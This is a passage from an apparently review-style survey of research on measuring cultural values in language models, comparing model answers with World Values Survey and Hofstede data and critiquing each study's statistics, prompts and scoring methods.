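The result also depends on how the statements are scored. In an appendix, Arora and colleagues scored each statement by one pole alone, and some of the correlations became significant. The word for "unimportant" may be so rare that its probability is mostly noise, in which case leaving it out would reveal a match that the main analysis missed. But a one-pole score is more sensitive to word frequency, and each additional analysis raises the chance of finding a significant correlation by luck. It is difficult to choose between these explanations without a baseline correction.

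### Why text and surveys might disagree

Arora and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch, assuming it is real. One is that unrepresentative people wrote the training text. Wikipedia's editors are a small, self-selected group, and people who write on the web differ from the general population, while the World Values Survey is designed to sample the whole country. The other is that people express themselves differently online and in a survey. An interviewer asks everybody how important family is, but hardly anyone writes on a web page that family is important, because few readers would dispute it, and those who do raise the subject may have something unusual to say.

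Both explanations are plausible, and both would apply to any model trained on text, however large. But they do not explain everything, because unrepresentative Wikipedia editors should have pushed mBERT and XLM in the same direction. The study also did not compare the models with the opinions expressed in their training text, so it is unclear whether the models failed to capture those opinions or captured them accurately from text that differed from the surveys.

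### Moral judgements in five languages

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, a German and Czech group, reached a similar conclusion by another method in the same year. Their short first report, *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?* (2022), left open how far a model's moral judgements vary by language. The full study, *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022), covers Arabic, Czech, German, English and Mandarin. It too is about values, not manners of speaking.

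Hämmerl and colleagues judged that word probabilities reflect moral values poorly, so they used sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent whole sentences. They inserted good and bad verbs into questions such as "Should I ___?" and found the direction in which the embeddings varied most, which ran roughly from bad to good. A new sentence's position along this direction gives its score, usually between −1 and 1.

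XLM-R needed further training to produce useful sentence embeddings. After that, its scores on simple statements in the five languages correlated with the ratings of human volunteers at 0.74 to 0.86. The model thus broadly distinguished right from wrong in every language. But the ratings came from one international group of volunteers, and nobody had chosen the statements to bring out cultural differences.

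The researchers scored matching film subtitles in German and English and in Czech and English, then read the 500 pairs with the largest gaps in score for each combination of models. Most of the very large gaps looked like mistakes. XLM-R gave the German for "Pure poison" a score of 0.65 and the English −0.69, probably because the German word for poison is "Gift". The German for "I'll strangle you!" scored 0.90, with no obvious explanation. A model trained only on German scored both phrases as bad. XLM-R is one of the three models that Arora and colleagues tested, so some of the differences they measured between languages may be similar mistakes.

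Hämmerl and colleagues also applied the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how much weight people give to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. No model reproduced the average pattern of any country for which there was data. The comparison is rough because the researchers had to reword many questions that the models handled poorly due to negation, and the human answers came largely from universities. In the German, Czech and American data, people within a country seemed to differ from one another more than the countries did.

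The way a model is trained can also remove differences. In a version of XLM-R trained on pairs of translated sentences, the moral scores in any two languages correlated at 0.92 or more. Without such pairs, the correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. Training a model to represent translations the same way is useful for many purposes, but it also teaches the model to treat a statement identically in Arabic and English.

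Studies of newer models report similar results. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) reports that multilingual models do not simply impose English moral norms on other languages, and that scores for the same language vary between models. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) covers 13 open models in six languages. It reports that moral judgements differ substantially between languages, while the reasoning behind them is more uniform and only partly matches the norms of human communities.

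### The same statements put to newer models

Choenni and colleagues gave the 237 statements to mT5, a later multilingual model, in three sizes from 0.3 to 1.2 billion parameters. This time, for each language, they correlated the model's answers to all the statements with the survey answers from the corresponding country. This helps with the problem of statistical power, because with 237 statements a correlation of about 0.13 is significant. The match was still poor for every size of model.

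This is stronger evidence of a mismatch than the 13-country correlations, but the mismatch is of a slightly different kind. The model does not rank statements from most to least endorsed in the same order as Romanians do. A model could get that order wrong in every country because of how the statements are worded, and still get the differences between countries right. Choenni and colleagues therefore also checked whether languages that were close together in the model belonged to countries with similar survey answers, and found only a weak relationship.

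The three sizes of mT5 agreed on about 80% of the answers, ranging from 72% or less in Serbian to 94% or more in Romanian. Further training on just 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia or news articles flipped between 7% and 35% of the answers, and training on 2,000 from the Bible or the Quran flipped between 9% and 43%. The content of the sentences seems to have mattered little. When training in different languages flipped the same answer, fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences were translations of one another.

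The changes also did not consistently bring a language's answers closer to the survey results from its own country. After training on Bible texts, the correlation between the model's German answers and the German survey results rose by 0.11, but the correlation with the Serbian results rose by 0.26. Its Vietnamese answers moved towards Germany's results and away from Vietnam's. Its Tagalog answers moved closer to the results of all four countries in the comparison: Germany, Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam. The model may have become better at answering like people in general, so the Tagalog result is not evidence that it learned anything about the Philippines.

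Chatbots can answer such questions directly, as ChatGPT did in the 2023 study by Cao and colleagues. Choenni and Shutova (2024), in *Self-Alignment*, turned the statements into prompts for five chat models and compared the answers with the majority view in each country. They asked every question ten times and counted it as misaligned if even one answer differed from the majority view. By this strict standard, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemini 1.5 Pro and CommandR were each misaligned on between 97 and 117 of the 237 questions when they answered in English and were compared with the United States. BLOOMz was misaligned on 197. The models generally did worse in other languages and for other countries, with Romanian and Greek among the worst.

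Choenni and Shutova then showed each model five survey answers from the target country before asking the question. In English, this improved the match for 51% to 73% of the misaligned questions, depending on the model, and the method also worked in other languages. They suggest that the five answers evoke a cultural profile that the model already has. A simpler possibility is that a model could get the answer right by following the pattern in the examples. The method worked best when the examples shared words with the question, as an answer about friends might with a question about family. Showing the models answers from the wrong country would help to distinguish between these explanations.

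A majority answer is also a crude measure of cultural difference. If most people in both Germany and Vietnam consider family important, a model that always answers "important" matches both countries without distinguishing them. Arora and colleagues' ranking of countries has statistical weaknesses, but it did require the models to distinguish between countries.

The most recent descendant of the method is Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*. They replaced the survey statements with 600 short dilemmas in English, such as whether to support a company's plan to swap religious holidays for elective ones. The model chooses between options A and B, and the score is

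P = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

where z₁ and z₂ are the model's raw scores for the two letters. The logarithm of P/(1 − P) is z₁ − z₂, which equals the difference between the two log probabilities, so this is the earlier score on a scale from 0 to 1. The improvement is in what the model has to predict. Because the software assigns the letters to the two poles at random, a preference for the letter A or the frequency of a word like "unimportant" no longer favours one pole systematically.

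Dang and colleagues compared answers from small versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, with survey results from Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. Telling a model that it was a person living in the country moved its answers only somewhat closer to the survey. A longer prompt worked better, especially for Vietnam and India, and they conclude that the models contain relevant cultural information that a fuller prompt makes accessible. But they wrote the longer prompt from the country's own World Values Survey answers, so part of the improvement may come from information in the prompt.

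## The view that chatbots flatten cultural differences

Researchers can ask a chatbot to answer as someone of a particular nationality, so they no longer have to use language as a proxy for country. Cao and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT in March 2023. They concluded that questions in English flatten the differences between societies and bias the answers towards American culture. That version of ChatGPT is obsolete, but other researchers have since tested both claims on newer models and many more countries. Nearly all of this work concerns values. The rest concerns which countries a model writes about, and none of it tests how a chatbot refuses, thanks or disagrees.

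### ChatGPT as the average citizen of five countries

Cao and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer Hofstede's 24 questions for an average American, Chinese, German, Japanese and Spanish person. They asked first in English, using two wordings, "For an average Chinese" and "In the Chinese culture setting", and then in the country's language. When ChatGPT gave no clear answer, they asked again until it chose one. For each country, they computed scores on the six dimensions and correlated them with the published scores.

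| Country | English, "average person" | English, "culture setting" | Local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.70 | 0.41 | – |
| China | −0.77 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Germany | −0.66 | −0.14 | 0.20 |
| Japan | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Spain | 0.26 | −0.06 | 0.32 |

The United States has the best match, and using the local language improves the match for the other four countries. But each correlation is based on only six points, so it has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, and none of the 14 does. The American correlation of 0.70 has a p-value of 0.12, and the Chinese correlation of −0.77 has a p-value of 0.07. The only significant correlation in the paper, 0.93, is between ChatGPT's English and Spanish answers for Spain, and it doesn't use data from Spaniards.

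A prompt's wording matters about as much as its language. Rewording the English prompt raised China's score from −0.77 to 0.32, most of the way to the 0.54 reached with a Chinese prompt, and removed much of the American lead.

Cao and colleagues checked how often ChatGPT repeated an answer when the prompt changed. Its answers to two English wordings matched on 19 of the 24 questions for the United States, 17 each for Germany, Japan and Spain, and 14 for China. Its answers in English and the local language matched on 19 questions for China, 18 for Germany, 14 for Spain and 10 for Japan. The 19 matches for China leave only five changed answers, but all six dimension scores changed, and each depends on four questions of its own, so at least six answers should have changed. ChatGPT sometimes named two neighbouring options at once, which seems to have produced half-point scores, and the researchers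 may have counted some of these answers as matches.

A few answers decide Cao and colleagues' result, because they had only one answer per question and prompt. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) notes that Hofstede's manual requires at least 20 respondents per group, and accordingly collects 20 sets of replies for each condition.

### Ranking the dimensions within one country

A deeper problem is that Cao and colleagues correlated scores across dimensions within one country, so the arbitrary constants in Hofstede's formulas affect the result. In a much larger study of the same kind, *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) avoided such correlations because they are "not meaningful" when the constants are unknown.

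The choice of constants matters a great deal. With the constants at zero, many of ChatGPT's scores are negative. The table below uses the English "average person" prompt and adds the smallest constant that raises ChatGPT's lowest score among the five countries to zero. All the scores then fall between 0 and 100, the range intended in the survey's manual.

| Dimension | Constant | US, published | US, ChatGPT | US, shifted | China, published | China, ChatGPT | China, shifted |
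|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 42.5 | 40 | 17.5 | 60 | 80 | 37.5 | 80 |
| Individualism | 0 | 91 | 35 | 35 | 20 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0 | 46 | 35 | 35 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Masculinity | 80 | 62 | −40 | 40 | 66 | −7.5 | 72.5 |
| Long-term orientation | 60 | 26 | −60 | 0 | 87 | −40 | 20 |
| Indulgence | 15 | 68 | 75 | 90 | 24 | 60 | 75 |
| Rank correlation with published scores | | | 0.70 | 0.35 | | −0.77 | 0.03 |

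ChatGPT's answers are the same in both versions, but the gap between the two countries' correlations shrinks from 1.47 to 0.32. Germany's correlation happens to stay at −0.66. The new correlations are no more correct than the old ones, because other constants would be just as legitimate. The survey does not define whether a country is more individualist than indulgent.

Comparing countries on a single dimension avoids the problem, and ChatGPT did make a striking mistake on individualism. In English, it gave China the highest score of the five countries, 52.5 against 35 for the United States, although the survey puts China far below the others. When asked in Chinese, it gave China −17.5, so using the local language corrected the order, at least for this dimension.

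### Whether English reduced the differences

The same scores can test the claim about flattening. For China, Germany, Japan and Spain, the gap between the highest and lowest score averages 70 points per dimension in English and 71 in the local languages. On three of the six dimensions, the gap is the same in both cases. The paper's direct evidence comes from two questions. In English, ChatGPT rated time for personal life as extremely important to the Japanese and interesting work as extremely important to the Chinese, but in Japanese and Chinese respectively, it rated them as moderately important.

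The English scores are also no closer together than the published ones. For the United States, China, Germany and Japan, they span 63 points on average, compared with 53 in the survey. The compression ratio (the model's spread divided by the surveyed spread) is therefore about 1.2, and flattening would put it below 1. This does not mean that ChatGPT exaggerated the differences, because single answers are noisy and noise widens the spread, but there is no sign in the data that it understated them.

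Cao and colleagues also tried to change ChatGPT's answer to the question about interesting work in China, on a scale where 1 means "of utmost importance". The answer went from 1.5 to 2.5 after a correct description of the culture, and to 1.0 after a false one. They conclude that ChatGPT is influenced by false information but not by irrelevant text. Yet the irrelevant text moved the answer furthest, to 3.5. Elsewhere in the paper, the same question receives a 1.0 without any added text, so a half-point shift on one question may be ordinary variation.

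### Naming a country to newer models

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, ran a more robust test, which they later extended to models released up to May 2024. They asked five GPT models ten questions that also appear in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The answers place each country and model on a map with two axes, one from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. They then measured the straight-line distance between each model and each of 107 countries and territories. All prompts were in English, and each model's position, except GPT-3's, is an average over ten wordings.

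When the prompt described only "an average human being", GPT-4o's cultural distance was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-4-turbo was closest to the Netherlands, GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden and GPT-4 to Australia. The United States was not among the three nearest countries for any of these four models. Tao and colleagues describe the default as resembling English-speaking and Protestant European countries, a much broader group than the United States alone.

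They then told the models that they were a person born and living in a particular country.

| Model | Mean distance, no country | Mean distance, country named | Countries where naming helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

Naming the country cut GPT-4o's distance from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but raised it from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland. The answers were almost exactly right for Finland before it was named, and naming it must have moved them by at least 2.23 units. The results for Switzerland and Luxembourg were similar to Finland's. A model that treats all countries alike would not produce these changes. GPT-4o evidently distinguishes Finns from people in general, but on these questions the differences it assumes are wrong or exaggerated.

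*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) criticizes early tests of country prompts for using too few models and too few responses. The basic effect has held up, though, and *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces it on open models. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tests newer systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 questions from the World Values Survey. It also finds that naming a country often changes the answers substantially, though not always toward those of the people who live there.

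### A common middle ground

The best evidence for flattening comes from Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*. They asked ten models, five American and five Chinese, to answer Hofstede's questions as an average person from each of 20 countries. Each model answered for every country three times in each of 20 languages. Averaged across the models, the countries' scores lie close together and near the middle of almost every dimension, while the published scores are far apart.

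This makes a simple measure of error misleading. India looked like the best match, but only because its published scores are close to the world average anyway. Sukiennik and colleagues therefore proposed a deviation ratio:

deviation ratio = (distance of the country's published scores from the global average) / (distance of the models' scores from the country's published scores)

Both distances are averages over the six dimensions. If a country is 20 points from the global average and the models miss it by 10, the ratio is 2. The United States scored 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13 and Japan at 1.03, with Bangladesh last at 0.59.

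Under this formula, a program that gave the global average for every country would always score exactly 1, though the paper does not discuss this. The models scored below 1 for 15 of the 20 countries, so they did worse on those countries than such a program would. For India, where they scored 1.02, they did about as well as it would.

The method's constants and its averaging across models could make the results look worse than they are. The constants affect the distance between a model and a country, so some of the error may come from them. They cannot explain why the countries cluster, because a constant shifts all countries equally. Averaging could explain the clustering, because if one model overstates Thai power distance and another understates it, their mean falls in the middle even though neither model's score does. The averages show that the models do not agree on a distinct profile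 for each country, which is slightly different from showing that each model flattens the differences between countries.

The American lead is large and is not limited to models from American developers. The Chinese models matched the United States better than the American models did, whether the prompt was in English or Chinese. Sukiennik and colleagues found that a country's ratio rises with the share of web content in its language, which suggests that training text explains the lead. However, that correlation depends largely on the United States, which is far ahead of the other countries on both measures.

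### Naming the country or using its language

Cao and colleagues reported that ChatGPT matched most cultures better when they asked it questions in the local language. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté separated the effect of the language from that of naming the country. In late 2024 and April 2025, they put 63 survey questions to ten models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to DeepSeek-V3. The questions covered 11 countries and languages, and first-language speakers corrected the translations. Using four types of prompt, each repeated 12 times, they collected 332,640 replies.

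Rigouts Terryn and Bulté used Pearson correlations to compare the model's answers with people's in two ways. A cross-cultural correlation takes one question or dimension and measures whether the model's answers vary from country to country as people's do. A profile correlation takes one country and measures whether the model's answers to 23 World Values Survey questions rise and fall with those of people there.

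| Prompt | Cross-cultural, Hofstede dimensions | Cross-cultural, World Values Survey | Profile of the intended country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country named | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Local language, country named | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| English, country named | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Changing only the prompt's language did worst on every measure. It changed the answers about as much as naming a country did, but mostly in ways unrelated to how people differ. Arora and colleagues found the same in gap-filling models. When the prompt already named the country, switching from English to the local language made the cross-cultural match worse. This may be because much of the models' knowledge about how countries compare comes from English text and is easier to retrieve with English questions. The local language had seemed to help in the ChatGPT study, but that study had far less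 data.

The study also compares how much answers vary between countries, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). On the World Values Survey questions, it averaged 0.21 for people and between 0.16 and 0.20 for the models, depending on the prompt. The models' answers varied nearly as much as people's overall, but they flattened the moral disagreements that divide societies most and added differences where there are few. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the figure was 0.59 for people and at most 0.29 for the models, which gave tolerant answers for almost every country. On abortion, it was 0.45 for people and at most 0.18 for the models. On the importance of politics, where countries barely differ (0.10), the models varied more than people did.

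Sometimes the added differences are caricatures. When asked to answer as a Dutch person, Gemini described its ideal job as leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields. Llama, answering as a Russian, sometimes opened its reply with "Comrade".

Despite this variation, the models' answers kept resembling those of the same few countries. With an English prompt for an Indian person, the answers correlated at 0.20 with those of Indians, 0.67 with those of Germans and 0.72 with those of Americans. Answers to the Dutch, American and German prompts correlated at 0.92, 0.87 and 0.85 with those of their own countries, but a model needs little cultural knowledge to match a country that its answers resemble by default.

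That default is hard to attribute to one country. When the prompts were in the local languages and named no country, the answers correlated on average at 0.75 with those of people in Germany, 0.73 with the United States, 0.71 with the Netherlands and 0.68 with Japan. Brazil came next, at only 0.35. People in the first four countries answer these questions much alike, so a survey cannot be used to distinguish an American default from a German one. Japan may rank high only because its people's answers resemble those from the other three countries.

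### Which country a model chooses

Japan also appears in a different kind of test. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, wrote 1,320 questions on cultural topics such as food, family and politics without specifying a location. They asked, for example, what values shape family life "in region/place", and told the models to pick the place themselves and be brief. They put the questions to eight models in 24 languages and used another model to extract the countries from the answers. Its extractions were 98% accurate on a sample of 264 items.

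The models most often referred to countries where the language of the prompt is official. Such countries made up between 43% (Command-R) and 78% (GPT-4o-mini) of references. The share was highest in languages with little text on the web, at 83% in Assamese, compared with 36% in Russian and 31% in English.

Among the remaining countries, Japan came first with 13,261 references, followed by the United States with 9,518. Five models named Japan more often, two named the United States more often, and Gemini named them equally often. The totals favour Japan somewhat, because English answers do not count towards the American total, and Japanese answers do not count towards Japan's. Excluding both languages, Japan has 10,368 references and the United States 8,782, and each country leads in 11 of the remaining 22 languages. In English, Japan had 2,893 references in 10,560 answers, nearly as many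 as all the countries where English is an official language combined. The United States led on geography and the economy, while Japan came third or fourth on politics and history.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply default to the United States. A user who writes in Greek or Indonesian will mostly get examples from Greece or Indonesia. But the prompt told the models to choose a place, and a person who is asked for an example of a traditional dance may pick one from Japan because it seems interesting, without assuming that the listener lives there. *Location Not Found* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary use. It gave 32 models only questions whose answers depended on an unnamed location. American answers made up 50% of the models' output but only 26% of the possible answers in the data. The excess ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage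 points for Grok 4.

Models default to the United States when they have to guess which country a question is about. The default is weaker when they choose an example, and when they answer questions about values, their answers resemble those of a wider group of rich countries that includes the United States. A model can show one of these tendencies without the others. For example, it could often write about Japanese festivals, which concerns what Hershcovich and colleagues call aboutness, while giving Dutch answers to the World Values Survey.

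Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also examined when in training the concentration appears. They compared pretrained models with versions trained further to follow instructions, using normalised entropy, which is 1 when a model names all countries equally often and 0 when it names only one. Further training lowered entropy from 0.78 to 0.66 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.81 to 0.63 in Mistral-7B. Entropy fell in all eight models compared except Gemma-2-9B, where it rose from 0.70 to 0.71. Most of the eight named more countries after the further training, but gave a larger share of their answers to Japan and the United States.

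For the OLMo models, whose developers publish the intermediate versions, most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. OLMo-2-7B fell from 0.84 to 0.63 at that step and then barely changed, ending at 0.64. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) likewise traces models' preferences for particular countries to training after pretraining, and finds that the language of the prompt strengthens or weakens them. If so, more balanced web text would not be enough to remove the concentration. However, the evidence from Fernandez de Landa and colleagues on this point is limited to English, and the pretrained models had to complete a sentence instead of answering a question, which may explain part of the difference.

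## The view that survey tests cannot measure a model's culture

Researchers disagree about whether models capture, distort or flatten cultural differences, but most treat a model's answers to survey questions as evidence of its culture. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that this method depends on three assumptions. Stability means a model's match with a culture stays about the same when a question's presentation changes but its meaning does not. Extrapolability means a match on a few issues predicts a match on others. Steerability means a prompt can reliably make a model answer as people from a given culture would.

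Khan and colleagues tested these three assumptions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, and found that none holds in general. Newer models have since replaced all five. Khan and colleagues accept that the assumptions may hold in specific circumstances, and do not consider survey tests fundamentally invalid. Nearly all the evidence concerns values, and only a test with cover letters comes close to addressing how people express themselves.

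### Changing the order and form of the answers

The stability test used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's polls. Each question had four ordered answers and results from 15 countries. One version of a question about the importance of religion ran from 1, "very important", to 4, "not at all important", and another reversed the order. The researchers also varied whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its full text.

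With all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of the step between neighbouring answers. Changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than that.

Changing the order of the answer options can change a model's apparent culture. In an invented example, answers are scored from 0 ("very important") to 1 ("not at all important"). People in country A average 0.30 and people in country B average 0.60. The model answers "2" regardless of the order, so its score depends on which option is listed second.

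| Order of options | Meaning of "2" | Model's score | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | rather important | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Least important first | not very important | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Average of both | – | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The model seems to share A's view of religion with the first order and B's with the second, but only because it favors the number 2.

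The benchmark of 0.114 is limited because Khan and colleagues did not measure how much people's answers would change if the same 180 questions had their options reversed. Survey researchers have long known that format affects people's answers too. The result therefore shows that a model's answer in one format is a poor guide to its match with a country, but not how much less stable models are than people. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on this comparison from a different subject. It covers three small models and reports that switching between fixed options, rating scales and open-ended answers often reversed the models' ranking, and that format affected the models differently from human respondents. It concludes that bias depends on the format and is not a fixed attribute of a model.

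### Rating cover letters

A model might give unreliable answers about its values and still act on stable ones. To check this, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs in pairs with opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of the six Hofstede dimensions. The five models then rated the letters. The researchers varied whether the model compared the two letters or rated each separately, whether the scale had four, five or six points, whether the model played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and whether it had to give reasons.

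The table shows how much each change affected the models' preferences, on a scale from −1 to 1. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect (p < 0.05).

| Dimension | Compared or separate | Scale length | Role | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
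| Masculinity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043* | 0.338* | 0.298 |

Fourteen of the 24 effects are significant, and asking for reasons had the largest effect. But some of the changes were less trivial than they look. Of the three prompts, only the one for the hiring manager mentioned an organization "focused on improvement and progress", which could well make a letter about long-term goals more attractive. The scales also score "very likely" differently, as 1 on the four-point and five-point scales but 0.8 on the six-point scale, so a model that gave this answer every time would still seem to have changed its answer.

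The effect sizes in the first and last columns are also hard to compare. The paper's formula multiplies each condition's average by its share of the ratings before subtracting, so unequal numbers of ratings would produce an effect even if the averages were identical. This may be why an effect of 0.298 is not significant when one of 0.283 is. The significance tests are less affected by this problem because they keep the group sizes fixed. They support the narrower conclusion that a model's preferences among cover letters depend on how the researcher asks about them, more for some dimensions than for others.

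### Predicting one issue from another

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues divided 65 countries among the five models, 13 to each. Each model answered Hofstede's 24 questions as a typical person from each of its countries, which gave every country a score on Hofstede's six dimensions. The researchers then used k-means, a standard algorithm, to group countries with similar scores, and compared the grouping based on all six dimensions with the groupings based on every smaller set of them.

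They compared groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often two groupings agree about whether to put a pair of countries together or apart. It is 1 when the groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. The index was close to 0 with only one or two dimensions and rose above 0.8 with most of them.

The same was true of the published human scores, so the result is more a warning about Hofstede's dimensions than a finding about language models. A country's power distance score does little to predict its indulgence score, whether the scores come from people or from a chatbot. The high values are also unsurprising, because a grouping based on five dimensions shares five-sixths of its data with the full one. And the test measures how countries group together, while the assumption is about how well a model matches a country. A direct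 test would check whether a model that answers like Brazilians about work also does so about religion.

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, comes closer to this. People's answers to some survey questions are correlated. For instance, those who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický repeatedly asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 143 questions from the World Values Survey and computed the correlation between every pair of answers across runs. He then compared these correlations with those across human respondents.

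One version of Mistral gave its reasons before each answer and chose its words with some randomness, as chatbots usually do. Its mean squared difference from American answers was 0.022, within the range found between Western countries (0.009 to 0.024). But its pattern of correlations between answers was 1.62 away from the American one, while the patterns of any two human populations in the study were 0.64 to 0.95 apart. The model matched the average American on individual questions, but its answers were not related to each other as Americans' answers are. If it shared some Americans' view of religion, a researcher would therefore have little reason to expect it to share their views on family life. It is debatable, though, whether repeated runs of one model should vary in the way that different people do.

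The same experiment is also evidence that Mistral's answers are unstable. When the software always picked the model's most probable next word, the difference from American answers rose from 0.022 to 0.188, far more than the 0.069 difference between Germany and Iran.

### Answering as a person from another country

To test steerability, Khan and colleagues reused the 180 opinion questions and the 15 countries. In a simple prompt, they told the model to imagine being a person from a given country and to convince readers that its answer came from a typical person there. For a stronger test, they used DSPy, a program that automatically searches for effective prompts. It tried instructions and sample answers on half of the questions, guided by the real survey results.

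The researchers treated each set of answers as a point in a space with one axis per question and measured the distances between points. The average distance between a model and a human population was 6.14 times the average distance between two human populations with the simple prompt, and 1.94 times with the optimized prompt. In a plot of the results, the 15 countries formed a tight cluster and the models' answers lay scattered outside it. Khan and colleagues conclude that people in any of these countries are a better stand-in for another country than a model told to imitate that country.

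This comparison is harsher on a model than it seems, because the human points are presumably national averages, while a model has to pick one of four options, as a single person would. The benchmark of 0.114 implies that two countries typically differ by 0.11 to 0.16 per question. If a person's answers typically differ from the national average by 0.3, a little less than one step between options, a citizen would have a ratio between 2 and 3, so the optimized prompt did at least as well as a citizen might.

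The 6.14 is odd for the opposite reason. It implies that the models' error on a typical question was at least 0.7, while choosing at random would give an error of about 0.4. Answers much worse than random suggest that the models misread the direction of the scale or that the scoring reversed some answers, because ignorance of the culture alone would not produce them.

Other studies find that steering works in part. Tao and colleagues found that naming a country brought GPT models closer to the survey results for most countries. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) does not use a survey but judges whether answers are appropriate in Arabic culture. It reports that adding one sentence asking for consistency with Arabic values raised Gemini 3.1's score from 3.92 to 4.57 and GPT-5's from 3.62 to 4.15. Both then scored higher than models built specially for Arabic. However, GPT-5's score on vice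 and prohibited things fell from 3.60 to 3.31.

More detailed instructions do not always help. Dang and colleagues found that, in several cases, their detailed cultural prompt left a model further from a country's survey results than their basic one. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) told each model to resolve moral dilemmas using its own stated ranking of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. This rarely made the models' choices fit the ranking better, and it made the Claude models' choices fit worse. Steering thus seems to work often enough to be useful, but researchers have to check it for each model and topic.

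### Adding a "no preference" option

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a well-known finding about how models value lives in different countries. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose repeatedly between two outcomes, A and B, and used the choices to compute how much the model valued each outcome. They reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. This finding concerns a model's attitude to people from different countries rather than whether it shares their values, but many cultural tests use the same method.

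In the new experiment, GPT-4o had to say whether it would rather save a person from one country or a person from another. The researchers tested every pair of 11 countries in both orders, three times each. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, some countries scored higher than others, as in the original study. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose that answer every time, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

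The two results are compatible. A person who sincerely says that all lives are equal may still lean one way when forced to choose, and a neutral option hides that leaning. The new experiment also compared one life with one life, where "no preference" is the obvious reply, while the original varied the numbers to compute exchange rates. The new experiment did not test whether GPT-4o would stay neutral between ten Americans and nine Pakistanis.

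Mazeika and colleagues also defend forced choice. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labelled A. With $10,000 on offer, it chose the money in both positions, and with $1,000, it chose the car. They interpret always picking A as the model's way of expressing indifference. Counting such cases as 50–50 improved their predictions of choices they had held back, which supports this interpretation.

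Mahajan and colleagues show that a neutral option can strengthen or weaken the match between a model's stated values and its choices in dilemmas, depending on where the option appears. They let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract, and the models did so in 48% to 100% of cases. Leaving those cases out improved the match. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the dilemmas also had neutral options, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many models, because too few clear choices remained.

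### Averaging over many formats

If a single format is unreliable, researchers can average the results from many. The average is stable when the errors fall in different directions, but averaging helps less when a model's answer doesn't depend on the question. The model in the religion example always answers "2", so its average is 0.50 however religious the countries are, and it will seem to match any country near the middle of the scale.

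Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much noise there is to average out. They put the ten questions from the study by Tao and colleagues to 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 30 versions that differed in tone and wording. For each model and question, they computed

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across random seeds + spread across prompts) / (spread between models)

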